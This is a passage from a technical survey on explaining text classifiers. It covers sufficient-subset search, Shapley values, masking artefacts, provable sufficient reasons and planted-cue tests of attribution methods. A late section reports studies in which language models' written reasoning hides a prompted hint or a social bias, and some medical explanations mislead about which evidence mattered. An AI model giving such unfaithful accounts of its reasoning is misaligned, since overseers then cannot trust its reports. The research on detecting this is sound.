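We run this on the either-sentence classifier with $\tau = 0.5$. Hiding R2 leaves 0.9 and hiding R1 leaves 0.8, so the algorithm hides R2 first and R1 second. It then restores R1, which gives 0.9, and reports {R1}. With R1 set aside, R2 still gives 0.8, so the search continues and reports {R2}. With both set aside, the output is 0.1, which is below $\tau$, so the search stops. For the classifier that needs both sentences, restoring R1 gives only 0.2, so the algorithm also restores R2 and reports the single subset {R1, R2}. The reported subsets therefore distinguish two classifiers that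 have identical Shapley values.

The result depends on the threshold. With $\tau = 0.85$, the algorithm would report only {R1} for the either-sentence classifier, because R2 alone gives 0.8. If the output reaches $\tau$ with everything hidden, the algorithm reports nothing. Carter and colleagues regard such an output as a default that no particular part of the input explains. For a fact-checker whose claim stays visible, an empty result shows that the claim's wording or the model's default was enough. In Carton's data, a classifier predicted "no attack" from an empty comment, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment got an almost perfect sufficiency score.

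Carter and colleagues prove that dropping any single part from a reported subset takes the output below $\tau$, as does hiding all the reported subsets together. The first guarantee is slightly weaker than full minimality, because dropping two or more parts at once could still leave a smaller sufficient subset. The algorithm hides everything before it builds a subset because the output can fall and then recover. For one handwritten 9, a digit classifier's confidence fell below the threshold of 0.7 as pixels were hidden, then rose above it again. Stopping at the first drop would have produced a much larger subset.

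To find *k* subsets of an input split into *p* parts, the algorithm runs the classifier on the order of $p^2k$ times. Finding the first subset takes 78 runs if the parts are the 12 sentences of an average FEVER document in ERASER, and 53,628 if they are the document's 327 tokens.

### Subsets that overlap

The reported subsets never overlap, which keeps the search computationally manageable but means it can miss evidence. Suppose R1 or R2 is enough for a classifier's prediction only when combined with R0, a sentence that says whom the text is about. The minimal sufficient subsets are {R0, R1} and {R0, R2}. The algorithm reports {R0, R1} and removes both sentences. R2 alone is not enough, so the search stops, and a user could wrongly conclude that R2 was no use to the classifier. Camburu and colleagues give a similar example with the review "Tastes good, refreshing", where either "good" or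 "refreshing" is enough only when combined with "Tastes".

Carter and colleagues chose disjoint subsets partly because a complete list could be too long to interpret. If a classifier gives its answer whenever the input includes any six of 12 sentences, it has 924 minimal sufficient subsets, and their algorithm would report two. But most fact-checks should be much simpler, and 12 sentences have only 4,096 subsets. A developer can run the classifier on all of them and keep every sufficient subset that contains no smaller sufficient one. This also finds overlapping subsets and needs no approximation. If 4,096 runs per claim are too many, the developer can test only subsets of at most two sentences, which takes 79 runs, including one with no sentences. Neither option is feasible for individual words.

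Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, look for all the evidence at once. They give each word a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust it by gradient descent. If the kept text only has to produce the label, the search selects the smallest set of strong words, such as those in R1. To include R2, they add a requirement like that of Yu's complement predictor, that the text left out must not produce the label. The user sees all the evidence highlighted together but can't tell whether R1 and R2 are alternatives or parts of one argument.

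### What the search found in beer reviews

Carter and colleagues applied their algorithm to a neural network that predicts a beer's aroma score from a review, on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the threshold for a positive prediction at 0.85. In one review that called the beer's nose phenomenal, they found three disjoint subsets that each kept the prediction positive. Removing only the first would still have left the prediction positive. Most reviews had just one or two such subsets.

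The subsets were short, with a median of 3.9% of the text. The importance of individual words is evidently a poor guide to which words suffice together. When Carter and colleagues built sufficient subsets by adding words in order of their importance scores, the median was 7.2% with LIME and 7.7% with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. In the worst cases, those two methods needed 84% and 90% of the review, compared with 17% for the backward search. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) report in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that even trying random subsets and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons when each method had about 1,000 runs of the model.

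Annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in 994 reviews that the network had not seen in training. When Carter and colleagues kept only those sentences, the positive prediction often did not survive. For one review that compared the beer to honey and nuts, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.62. For another, it rose by 0.003. The better the annotators' sentences preserved the score, the more the algorithm's subsets tended to overlap with them (the correlation was 0.49). So the positive prediction often depended on text that people did not consider relevant to aroma. The amount of hidden text is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because the algorithm's subsets hid even more and still gave a positive prediction.

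The subsets also revealed spurious cues. A second network with a different architecture was about as accurate as the first, but for some reviews "delicious" or "very nice" alone was enough for it to predict a good aroma. Carter and colleagues infer that it was worse at separating aroma from other aspects of the beer. Subsets that sufficed for one network were typically not enough for the other, so we can infer little about one classifier from what suffices for another.

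### One answer with two defensible explanations

Camburu and colleagues use models made of explicit rules, so nobody can dispute how they work. One model scores film reviews as follows:

1. If the review contains "very good", return 0.9.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6.
4. Otherwise, return 0.

The score for "The movie was good, it was actually nice" is 0.7. One explanation is that only "nice" matters, since the model reached its second rule and stopped. Another is that "good" matters too, because without "nice" the score would be 0.6 with "good" and 0 without it. The minimal sufficient subset for a score of 0.7 is {"nice"}, while the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good".

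The two explanations differ more for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. The minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}. But the Shapley value of "nice" is 0.37, about three times the 0.12 for "very", although the model never reached the rule about "nice". Camburu and colleagues conclude that both explanations are correct but describe different things. The subset shows which words were crucial with the whole review present, while the Shapley values show each word's average importance across many shortened versions of it. It is therefore unfair to evaluate a method designed to give one kind of explanation against the other kind.

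Which subsets suffice also depends on what counts as "the same decision". Camburu and colleagues treat 0.6 and 0.7 as different sentiments, so "good" is not sufficient in the first review. With a threshold of 0.5, Carter's algorithm would report both {"nice"} and {"good"}.

Sometimes a minimal subset hides evidence that the model used. Another of Camburu's models adds up the scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. A review calls the appearance amazing, the smell good and the taste bad. The scores for smell and taste cancel out, so the minimal subset contains only "amazing" and "appearance". The Shapley values include the words on smell and taste, but they don't make the cancellation clear.

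### Backup reasons and reasons that act together

It may seem that the either-sentence classifier must have used R1, R2 or both, and that we only need a better test to find out which. But consider two programs. The priority program returns 0.9 if it finds R1, looks for R2 only if R1 is missing and then returns 0.8, and otherwise returns 0.1. The adding program always reads both sentences and returns

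$$\min(0.9,\; 0.1 + 0.8\,r_1 + 0.7\,r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a visible sentence and 0 for a hidden one. The two programs give the same output for all four combinations of sentences, so no experiment that only hides sentences can distinguish them. Yet R2 was an unused backup in the priority program, while in the adding program it contributed alongside R1.

Philosophers have long discussed this distinction as a problem for the "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. They call it preemption when a backup would have produced the effect had the actual cause been absent. In a standard example, included in *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), a general's order causes a private to act, and a major's order would have had the same effect if the general had given none. When several causes act together and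 none is necessary, it is usually called overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) compares the but-for test with the theory of Halpern and Pearl, which also considers what would happen if we changed some other things at the same time. For instance, R1 makes a difference when R2 is hidden. Both sentences are therefore candidates again, but we still need to know the steps between sentence and answer to classify R2 as a backup.

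"The sentence it used" is therefore well defined for the priority program but not for the adding program, and we should not assume that it is for a neural network. Often the user doesn't need to know which sentence was used. Suppose Crawford's biographer shows that R1 is an error and asks whether the answer would be the same without it. It would be for both programs, and the list of sufficient subsets is enough to show this.

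Editing a sentence to contradict the claim can reveal more than deleting it. Suppose we rewrite R2 so that its marriages add up to two, and that a contradicting sentence counts as −1 in the adding program. The adding program's output then falls to 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.2. The priority program still returns 0.9, because it finds R1 and never reads R2.

We can also intervene inside the model with activation patching, which records one internal component's activity on an altered input and substitutes it during a run on the original input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that this has the same weakness as the but-for test, because changing one component at a time systematically misses components that can each produce the answer alone. Backup components are easier to find, since we can disable one component and look for another that takes over. Finding causes that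 act together requires searching over sets of components, and a model has far more components than a document has sentences.

One remedy is to measure an intermediate value instead of the final answer. In the adding program, deleting R2 lowers the sum before the 0.9 cap from 1.6 to 0.9, even though the output stays the same. In the priority program, deleting R2 changes nothing the program computes. Mueller took a similar step with Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis had looked only for components that affected the next word, and one component that represents "the next item in a series" seemed to have no inputs. When Mueller measured that component's own activity, he found inputs from earlier components that detect numbers and increasing sequences.

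But a chain of such effects does not prove that the answer depends on a sentence. Mueller repeats a well-known example in which a boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived had there been no boulder. Similarly, R1 may activate a component that matters to the answer even though the answer does not depend on R1.

### The objection that masked inputs are unlike real ones

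Zheng and colleagues object to predict-select-verify because a classifier may respond arbitrarily to text with most of the words hidden. This objection applies more strongly to a search that tries thousands of fragments and keeps those that suffice.

Hiding text can even create a new reason. Another rule-based model in Camburu's paper scores a beer's taste by linking each word of praise to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", it links the second "amazing" to "smell". If we hide "smell" and the first "amazing", the model links the second one to "Tastes" instead. The search then finds {"Tastes", second "amazing"} sufficient, although the second "amazing" did not contribute to the score for the full review.

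Carter and colleagues tried to choose a mask that carries little information, so they replaced each hidden word with the average of all the word representations in the vocabulary. In 10,000 trials on single words, this changed the predictions about as much as substituting a random word, and less than deleting the word or replacing it with zeros. But these trials hid only one word at a time, while the subsets they report usually leave more than 90% of the review hidden.

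Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used backward selection to pick out 5% of the pixels in small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object. One network classified the images from these pixels alone with 92.5% accuracy, the same as for whole photographs, while four people managed 19.2%. To test whether this was an artefact of masking, the researchers trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks also reached 92.5% on new images, compared with 50.3% for networks trained on random pixels. The researchers concluded that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset.

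This reply answers only part of the objection. The new networks were trained on masked images, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their success. But a network that had already classified the whole photograph chose the pixels, so the new networks may have learned a code for the label, as L2X's predictor did. Results for networks trained on whole photographs support this possibility. One classified its own specks with 94.8% accuracy, while a second network of the same design, trained separately, got only 25.8% of them right.

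The usual objection is that when a masked input lowers a model's confidence, we can't tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input was responsible. Hase and colleagues argue that for one trained model there is no such ambiguity, because replacing the words changed the output. They worry instead about how users will interpret the result. Users expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but if training never included masked text, the model's response to it depends largely on random starting values and on settings that nobody chose for this purpose.

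Their remedy is to train the model on masked text as well. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words and has the same label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked text. It also changed the scores, as the table shows for BERT in percentage points. In each case, a random search chose the words.

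| Dataset and score | Ordinary training | Training with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, sufficiency | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| SNLI, comprehensiveness | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 32.5 | 18.8 |

On SNLI, the search found small subsets that made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did. When the model had been trained on masked text, even the best subsets the search found left it 15.4 points less confident than the full text did. Many of the original subsets were probably sufficient only because the ordinary model handled fragments oddly. On FEVER, sufficiency hardly changed, so the objection seems less serious there.

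The fall in comprehensiveness on FEVER is harder to interpret. Training on fragments may have taught the model to rely on whatever evidence remains, which would make a second sufficient sentence more useful to it. It may also have taught the model to answer from the claim's wording. Hase and colleagues never hide the claim, so many of the masked copies must have contained a claim, its label and no evidence. A developer who adopts this training should therefore repeat the claim-only and symmetric tests afterwards. The training also produces a different model, whose subsets explain the deployed classifier only if the developer deploys that new model.

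Carton and colleagues tested RoBERTa on annotated rationales alone, after training it on either full texts or rationales. Training on rationales gave higher accuracy on four of six datasets, which indicates that some of the accuracy lost by hiding text came from the unfamiliar format rather than from missing evidence.

Fact-checkers can avoid the worst of this by hiding whole sentences. A Wikipedia introduction with four sentences removed still looks like a short introduction, whereas a dozen scattered words look like nothing in the training data. Replacing the hidden sentences with ones from an unrelated page is a useful second test, and a subset that suffices under both tests is more credible than one that suffices under only one.

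### Subsets that suffice whatever replaces the rest

Other researchers avoid choosing a mask by requiring the answer to stay the same for every possible replacement within some range. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, call a subset *S* sufficient if

$$\arg\max_j f(x_S;\, \tilde{x}_{\bar{S}})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j \quad \text{for all } \tilde{x} \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x$$

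The features in *S* keep their values, and all the others may take any values in the range. This requirement is much stronger than Carter's, which covers only one replacement for each hidden part.

It also distinguishes the two programs that deletion could not tell apart, if we let any sentence replace a hidden one. In the priority program, R1 is sufficient because no replacement for R2 can change the answer. In the adding program, a contradictory replacement for R2 lowers the output to 0.2, so only R1 and R2 together are sufficient.

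Bassan and colleagues use software that proves properties of neural networks. In their example, a network has inputs 0, 1 and 1. They fix the last two and let the first vary from 0 to 1. The score for the predicted class then stays between 46 and 55, and the score for the other class between 15 and 22. Since the ranges don't overlap, the last two inputs are provably sufficient. To find a minimal subset, the algorithm starts with all the features and tries dropping each in turn, keeping it if the proof fails without it. This gives one minimal subset, and a different order may give another.

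The algorithm needs a proof for every feature, and each proof is an NP-complete problem. Bassan and colleagues therefore merge neurons that behave alike, which gives a smaller network whose output is a range guaranteed to contain the original output. Any subset that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original. If the subset is too large, they restore some of the neurons and try again. They report finding much smaller subsets in much less time than earlier methods of this kind. They also found that most subsets from faster methods without proofs were not sufficient by this definition. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest possible sufficient subset is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP.

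These proofs don't yet answer our question about sentences. The range $\epsilon$ makes sense for the brightness of a pixel, but a small change to the numbers that represent a word does not turn one sentence into another. If we allow any replacement for the other sentences, R1 alone cannot guarantee a good fact-checker's answer, because the answer should change, or at least become less confident, when another sentence in the document contradicts R1. The only subset that guarantees the answer may then be the whole document. A developer can instead keep R1 and replace the rest of the document with sentences from a fixed list, testing unrelated and contradictory sentences separately. If the answer stays the same with the unrelated sentences, R1 is enough in the ordinary sense. If it also stays the same with every contradiction, the classifier is probably not using the rest of the document, or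 it may be relying on the claim's wording.

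## Testing explanations with a planted cue

To check whether LIME or any other method explains a classifier correctly, we have to know what the classifier relied on, and for a trained neural network we usually don't. Experimenters get around this by planting a cue, an artificial feature that they add to the training data and that determines the label, so that they know what the trained classifier relies on. Then they check whether explanations of its answers identify the cue.

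### Planting a cue and confirming that the model uses it

A test of explanations for a fact-checker could go as follows:

1. Choose two marker words that don't occur in the data, one for "supports" and one for "refutes".
2. Add training examples in which the marker always matches the label. Assign these labels at random, so that nothing else in the text predicts them.
3. Train the fact-checker on this data, and train a control model of the same design on the original data.
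4. Edit test documents so that the marker and the evidence disagree. If the model relies on the marker, swapping the marker will change the answer and rewriting the evidence will not.
5. Explain both models' answers to the same documents and compare.

The random labels in step 2 are necessary because a model may ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) criticises an earlier experiment on photographs of dogs and birds for this reason. The background always matched the animal, and the experimenters assumed that the model used only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on the same photographs could also classify them from the animal alone. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019).

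Deleting the marker in step 4 is not enough, because in the Crawford document the model may use R1 instead and still answer "supports". Each label also needs its own marker. If only supported claims had one, the model could answer "refutes" because the marker was missing, and an explanation can't highlight a missing word.

Suppose we run this test on 100 documents, each containing both the "supports" marker and a sentence that really supports the claim. Both models answer "supports" every time. The table gives invented counts of what one explanation method ranks highest.

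| Ranked highest | Model that relies on the marker | Control model that relies on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| the marker | 35 | 10 |
| the evidence sentence | 55 | 80 |
| something else | 10 | 10 |

For the model that relies on the marker, only 35 explanations are faithful, although annotators would approve of 55. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, seeing the evidence sentence lowers a user's estimate of the chance that the marker decided the answer only from 50% to 41% (55 out of 135). A developer who can compare all 100 explanations learns more, because the marker comes first much more often for one model than for the other. The method can therefore reveal a cue in a dataset even when it is too unreliable to explain a single decision.

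### Three kinds of cue and many disagreements

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in SST-2, in IMDB's longer film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They invented special tokens and used them in three ways:

- **Single token:** #0 or #1 gives the label.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 gives the label only if another special token is also in the text.
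- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label.

They copied real examples, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label to match, which made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also added a single special token to some ordinary examples, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. When every test example contained the cue, the models trained with the cue got at least 99.7% of the labels right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. On the original test sets, the cue-trained models lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy on average, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the cue.

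Besides LIME, Bastings and colleagues tested methods based on the gradient, which measures how quickly the output *f* changes as we change the numbers that represent a word. A word has a vector $x_i$ of *d* numbers, so its gradient is a vector too, and there are several ways to reduce it to one score:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \big(\nabla_{x_i} f\big)_j \qquad\qquad \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

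These are the gradient's length, its mean, and the gradient times the input. The researchers also tested integrated gradients.

The main score is precision, the share of a method's *k* top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, where *k* is the number of tokens in the cue. The table shows precision as a percentage, which we averaged over the three datasets. For LIME and integrated gradients, we used one of the better settings.

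| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient, length | 99 | 95 | 99 | 77 | 51 | 53 |
| gradient, mean | 41 | 42 | 42 | 37 | 33 | 36 |
| gradient times input | 43 | 45 | 43 | 100 | 60 | 87 |
| integrated gradients | 80 | 57 | 60 | 100 | 77 | 77 |
| LIME | 99 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 78 | 77 |

The length and the mean come from the same gradient, but on BERT the length finds the cue almost every time and the mean finds it less than half the time. The best method for BERT is also one of the worst for the LSTM. Other settings matter too. For BERT with the single-token cue in the toxicity data, the precision of integrated gradients fell from 70% to 28% when Bastings and colleagues explained the model's probability instead of its logit.

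The methods also disagree about individual words. In one SST-2 sentence, gradient length scored "eastwood" highest, LIME and gradient times input scored it lowest, and integrated gradients scored it in the middle. Some of this disagreement may arise because the scores mean different things. Gradient length is never negative, so a word that counts strongly against the label could rank first by gradient length and last by LIME. Still, the highlights would not clearly show a developer whether the model reacts to actors' names.

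An explanation method can have a precision of 75% on a two-token cue and still rank one of the tokens far down. For BERT on IMDB's token-in-context cue, LIME had a precision of 77%, but a reader would have to go down to the 97th word of its ranking on average to find both tokens, compared with the second word for gradient length. A developer who saw only the token #1 would think that it decided the label alone, and would mispredict the model's answer whenever the other token was missing.

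Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, and precision doesn't measure false alarms. A method that highlighted every unusual token, whether or not the model used it, would also score 100%.

### Telling a cue from words that look like it

Zhou and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake, using ordinary words. They took 12,000 beer reviews and kept each label with probability *r*, otherwise flipping it. A classifier with two labels that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most

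$$\max(r,\ 1-r)$$

so any model that does clearly better must be using the cue. With *r* = 0.5, the original text carried no information about the label. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. All their models got over 97% of the labels right, which they could only have done by using the articles.

An LSTM with attention gave the articles an average of 10.3% of its attention over 11 training runs, although they were its only source of information. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, so this was only slightly more than they would get from an even spread. The network had probably copied information from the articles into its representations of neighbouring words before the attention step. If so, the weights correctly show which representations the model combined, but not which words the information came from, which is what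 a user wants to know.

In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were either all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention, and by subtraction the useless ones received about 12.6%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested Lei's select-then-predict model and the 2019 variant by Bastings, Aziz and Titov. When all the articles were useful, both models selected them almost perfectly, except that the variant tended to pick the first few words of the review at its lowest selection rate. When only half the articles were useful, the rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but they included useless ones and missed useful ones, especially in Lei's model.

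Missing a useful article is not necessarily a fault, because each one is enough to reveal the label. Including a useless one is worse, because a reader will assume it mattered. A quota caused part of this problem, since the models had to select 3% to 9% of the words and only about 4% were useful articles. But precision was well below what the quota allowed, so a reader can't tell which of the selected words the predictor used.

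### A select-then-predict model as a test bed

We can also test explanations on a model trained on natural text, if we can establish that some of the words played no part in its answer. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) uses Lei's model on beer reviews. The model selects some of the words in a review and passes only those to its predictor, so an explanation that ranks an unselected word highest looks like an obvious mistake.

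An unselected word can still influence the answer through the selector. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake. In their example, the selector passes only "very" to the predictor if the review contains "very good", and only "not" if it contains "not good". The word "good" matters in both cases, but the predictor never receives it.

To exclude such cases, they ran the selector a second time on the selected words alone and kept a review only if the selection stayed the same:

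$$S(S(x)) = S(x)$$

The selector in the example selects nothing when it is given only "very", so the review fails. If a review passes, removing all its unselected words does not change the prediction.

Camburu and colleagues present this as proof that the unselected words contributed nothing, but the proof holds only if removing an influential word always changes the prediction. Suppose a selector bases its prediction on R2 but shows R1, and would also show R1 if R1 were the only sentence. The Crawford document would then pass the check even though R2 determined the prediction. An explanation that highlighted R2 would be faithful, but the test would count it as an error.

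They also needed selected words that were certainly relevant, so they counted a selected word only if removing it alone changed the predicted score by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They discarded reviews with no such word. We calculate that the two checks left 23% of the reviews for look, 12% for smell and 20% for palate. Redundant words fail the second check because removing just one of them barely changes the score. The test therefore leaves out many of the reviews with several sufficient pieces of evidence, which are the hardest to explain.

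The table shows the percentage of the remaining reviews on which each method made a mistake. L2X, used here as a post-hoc method, picks a fixed number of words to represent another model's decision.

| Method | Unselected word ranked first: look | Smell | Palate | Unselected word ranked above a relevant one: look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2 | 14.8 | 2.9 | 24.4 | 32.1 | 13.9 |
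| SHAP | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.5 | 9.2 |
| L2X | 6.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 31.6 | 29.8 |

In one review, the palate model selected only "gorgeous", but LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first. "Mouthfeel" is the more plausible reason for a palate score, so people judging the explanations by common sense might have preferred the wrong one.

In the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu is more cautious about what the test establishes, acknowledging that it wrongly penalises a method for highlighting a second sufficient set of words that the selector left out. As a partial remedy, Camburu suggests running the model on the unselected words alone. If they produce the original prediction, they contain another sufficient set. This check would detect R2, but not a set that shares a word with the selected one.

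### Cues that nobody told people to look for

A developer who already suspects a cue can test it without an explanation, by editing the cue and seeing whether the answer changes. Explanations are most needed for cues that nobody suspects. The tests so far don't cover this case, because the experimenters knew which words to look for in the ranking.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied unknown cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as ordinary if, for every cue, fewer than 10% switched.

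A similarity score measured how closely each explanation matched an ideal one that marks only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs with a tag, four attribution methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on the model that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 on the ordinary model, which ignored it. The methods highlighted the tag in both cases, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model used it. When the cue was a blurred background, scores for the model that relied on it were only 0.29 to 0.35.

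To imitate a developer who doesn't know about the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' explanations on images without it. They conclude that the attribution methods gave no sign of the tag, but for three of the four methods, similarity on the dog photographs was only about 0.4, so the explanations did differ. However, two ordinary models with different random starting values might differ as much, and a developer normally has no ordinary model for comparison.

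Their user study gives more direct evidence. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | No warning: ordinary model | No warning: model using a cue | Warning: ordinary model | Warning: model using a cue |
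|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or concept activation rated the faulty model 3, one point lower than the ordinary one. A 3 is the middle of the scale and is unlikely to stop anyone from deploying the model. The only people who clearly rejected the faulty model had received a warning and seen concept activation. Concept activation measures how strongly a class responds to a concept. Someone has to choose the concept and supply example images, so the method can't find a cue that nobody has thought of.

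*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with Adebayo and colleagues and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task.

A planted cue may be easier to spot in text than in images, since an invented token such as #1 stands out in a list of highlighted words. Natural cues seldom stand out like this. If an explanation highlights "did not" in a refuted claim, a reader will probably take it for part of the evidence. Other natural cues, such as the length of a hypothesis in SNLI, don't correspond to any word an explanation could highlight.

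### Whether the results carry over to natural cues

Planted cues are usually stronger than natural ones and easier to separate from real evidence. Bastings's tokens determine the label every time they apply, whereas FEVER's "did not" is less reliable and is part of the claim's meaning. The cues that UNMASK confirmed on MultiNLI shifted BERT's probabilities only moderately on average. A method that always finds a planted token such as #1 could still miss a natural cue that slightly influences many predictions.

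A failure on a planted cue is more informative than a success. If a method misses a word that decides every answer, we have little reason to trust it when that word is one influence among several. Gradient methods may be an exception, because gradients can shrink almost to zero when a model is very confident, as it may be with a perfect cue. A success may not carry over even to a slightly different planted cue. On IMDB, gradient times input always found the single-token cue in the LSTM, but its precision on the token-in-context cue was 35%.

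Zhou and colleagues made their planted cues more natural in experiments on photographs of similar birds. They first varied how visible the cue was. SHAP found larger watermarks more easily, but developers most need help with cues that are hard to see. The other methods showed no consistent pattern.

They also raised *r* from 0.5 towards 1, so that the birds also helped to predict the label. According to Shapley values, a cue in a near-perfect model should then get at least 1.5 − *r* of the credit, or 70% when *r* is 0.8. Many explanations fell outside this range. SHAP's scores for the watermark fell as the birds became more informative, as expected, but its scores for the other cues did not.

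This experiment also shows that a more realistic setup can make it harder to know which evidence the model uses. When *r* is 1, the bird and the cue both predict the label perfectly, so we can no longer tell from high accuracy which one the model uses. We can recover some certainty by checking each input separately. For example, we could plant a cue that matches the label 80% of the time, then keep only the test documents on which swapping the cue changes the answer and contradicting the evidence does not. We would know the reason for each of these answers, even though the cue is no stronger than a natural one. But this would exclude the documents on which the cue and the evidence both affect the answer, and those may be the most common in practice.

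Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before explaining a real model. The developer trains a similar model that has to use a known cue, then checks whether the planned explanation method reveals it. For a fact-checker, an ordinary phrase in the claim would be a better cue than an invented token, because FEVER's own cues are ordinary phrases. The dry-run model should have the same architecture as the real one, because the methods performed so differently on BERT and the LSTM.

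### Planted cues in language models

With a large language model, an experimenter can put the cue in the prompt instead of the training data, for instance by hinting that a particular answer is correct. One common test counts the model's written reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its tests replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. A change shows that the answer depended on the written reasoning, but the hint may have shaped that reasoning, and someone reading it to find out what decided the answer won't learn about the hint.

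*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) uses more natural edits, in which a second language model changes one concept in a question while keeping the question realistic. Matton then compares the concepts that affect the answer with those the explanation presents as influential. On a task about social bias, some explanations hid the bias's influence on the answer. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had mattered.

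These tests have to control for length, because a longer explanation is more likely to include the cue by chance, and one that highlights the whole document always includes it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) covers 75 language models with up to 72 billion parameters and finds that a correlation-based faithfulness score is very sensitive to how wordy the explanations are. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a similar problem with scores that hide part of the input, where a method can do better because more of the text stays visible. It therefore compares methods only when they keep the same expected amount of information. A planted-cue test should likewise give every method the same number of words.

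## Checking the evidence that language models quote

Many developers now build a fact-checker by giving a general language model a claim and a document and asking for a label and a supporting sentence. Suppose the model labels the claim about Joan Crawford's four marriages "supports" and quotes R1, "Crawford married four times." A program can confirm that R1 occurs in the document, but nothing in the design ensures that the model based its label on R1. The prompt contains the whole document, so the model may have used R2. Its training data probably also included text about Crawford, so it may not have needed the document at all. Asking for the quotation first doesn't solve this, because the model can determine the label internally before it writes anything.

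There was less reason to worry about memory in earlier work on models that explain themselves. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2021) trained the text generator T5 to write a label and an explanation together. They checked whether noise in the input damaged both at about the same point, and whether the same input words mattered for both. T5 did well on these checks, but a label and an explanation can depend on the same words without the explanation being the reason for the label. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) found that learning to explain could make models rely less on spurious cues when training data were scarce, but tended to make them rely more on those cues when data were plentiful.

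Both groups trained their models on human-written explanations for a particular task. A model that developers only prompt has no such training, and a newer model has learned far more facts that it could use instead of the document. Some of the newer tests also ignore redundant evidence. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers ask a model to list the words behind its label, remove those words, and check whether the label changes. A model that used R1 and correctly listed R1's words could fail this test because R2 would still support the claim.

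### Correct and faithful citations

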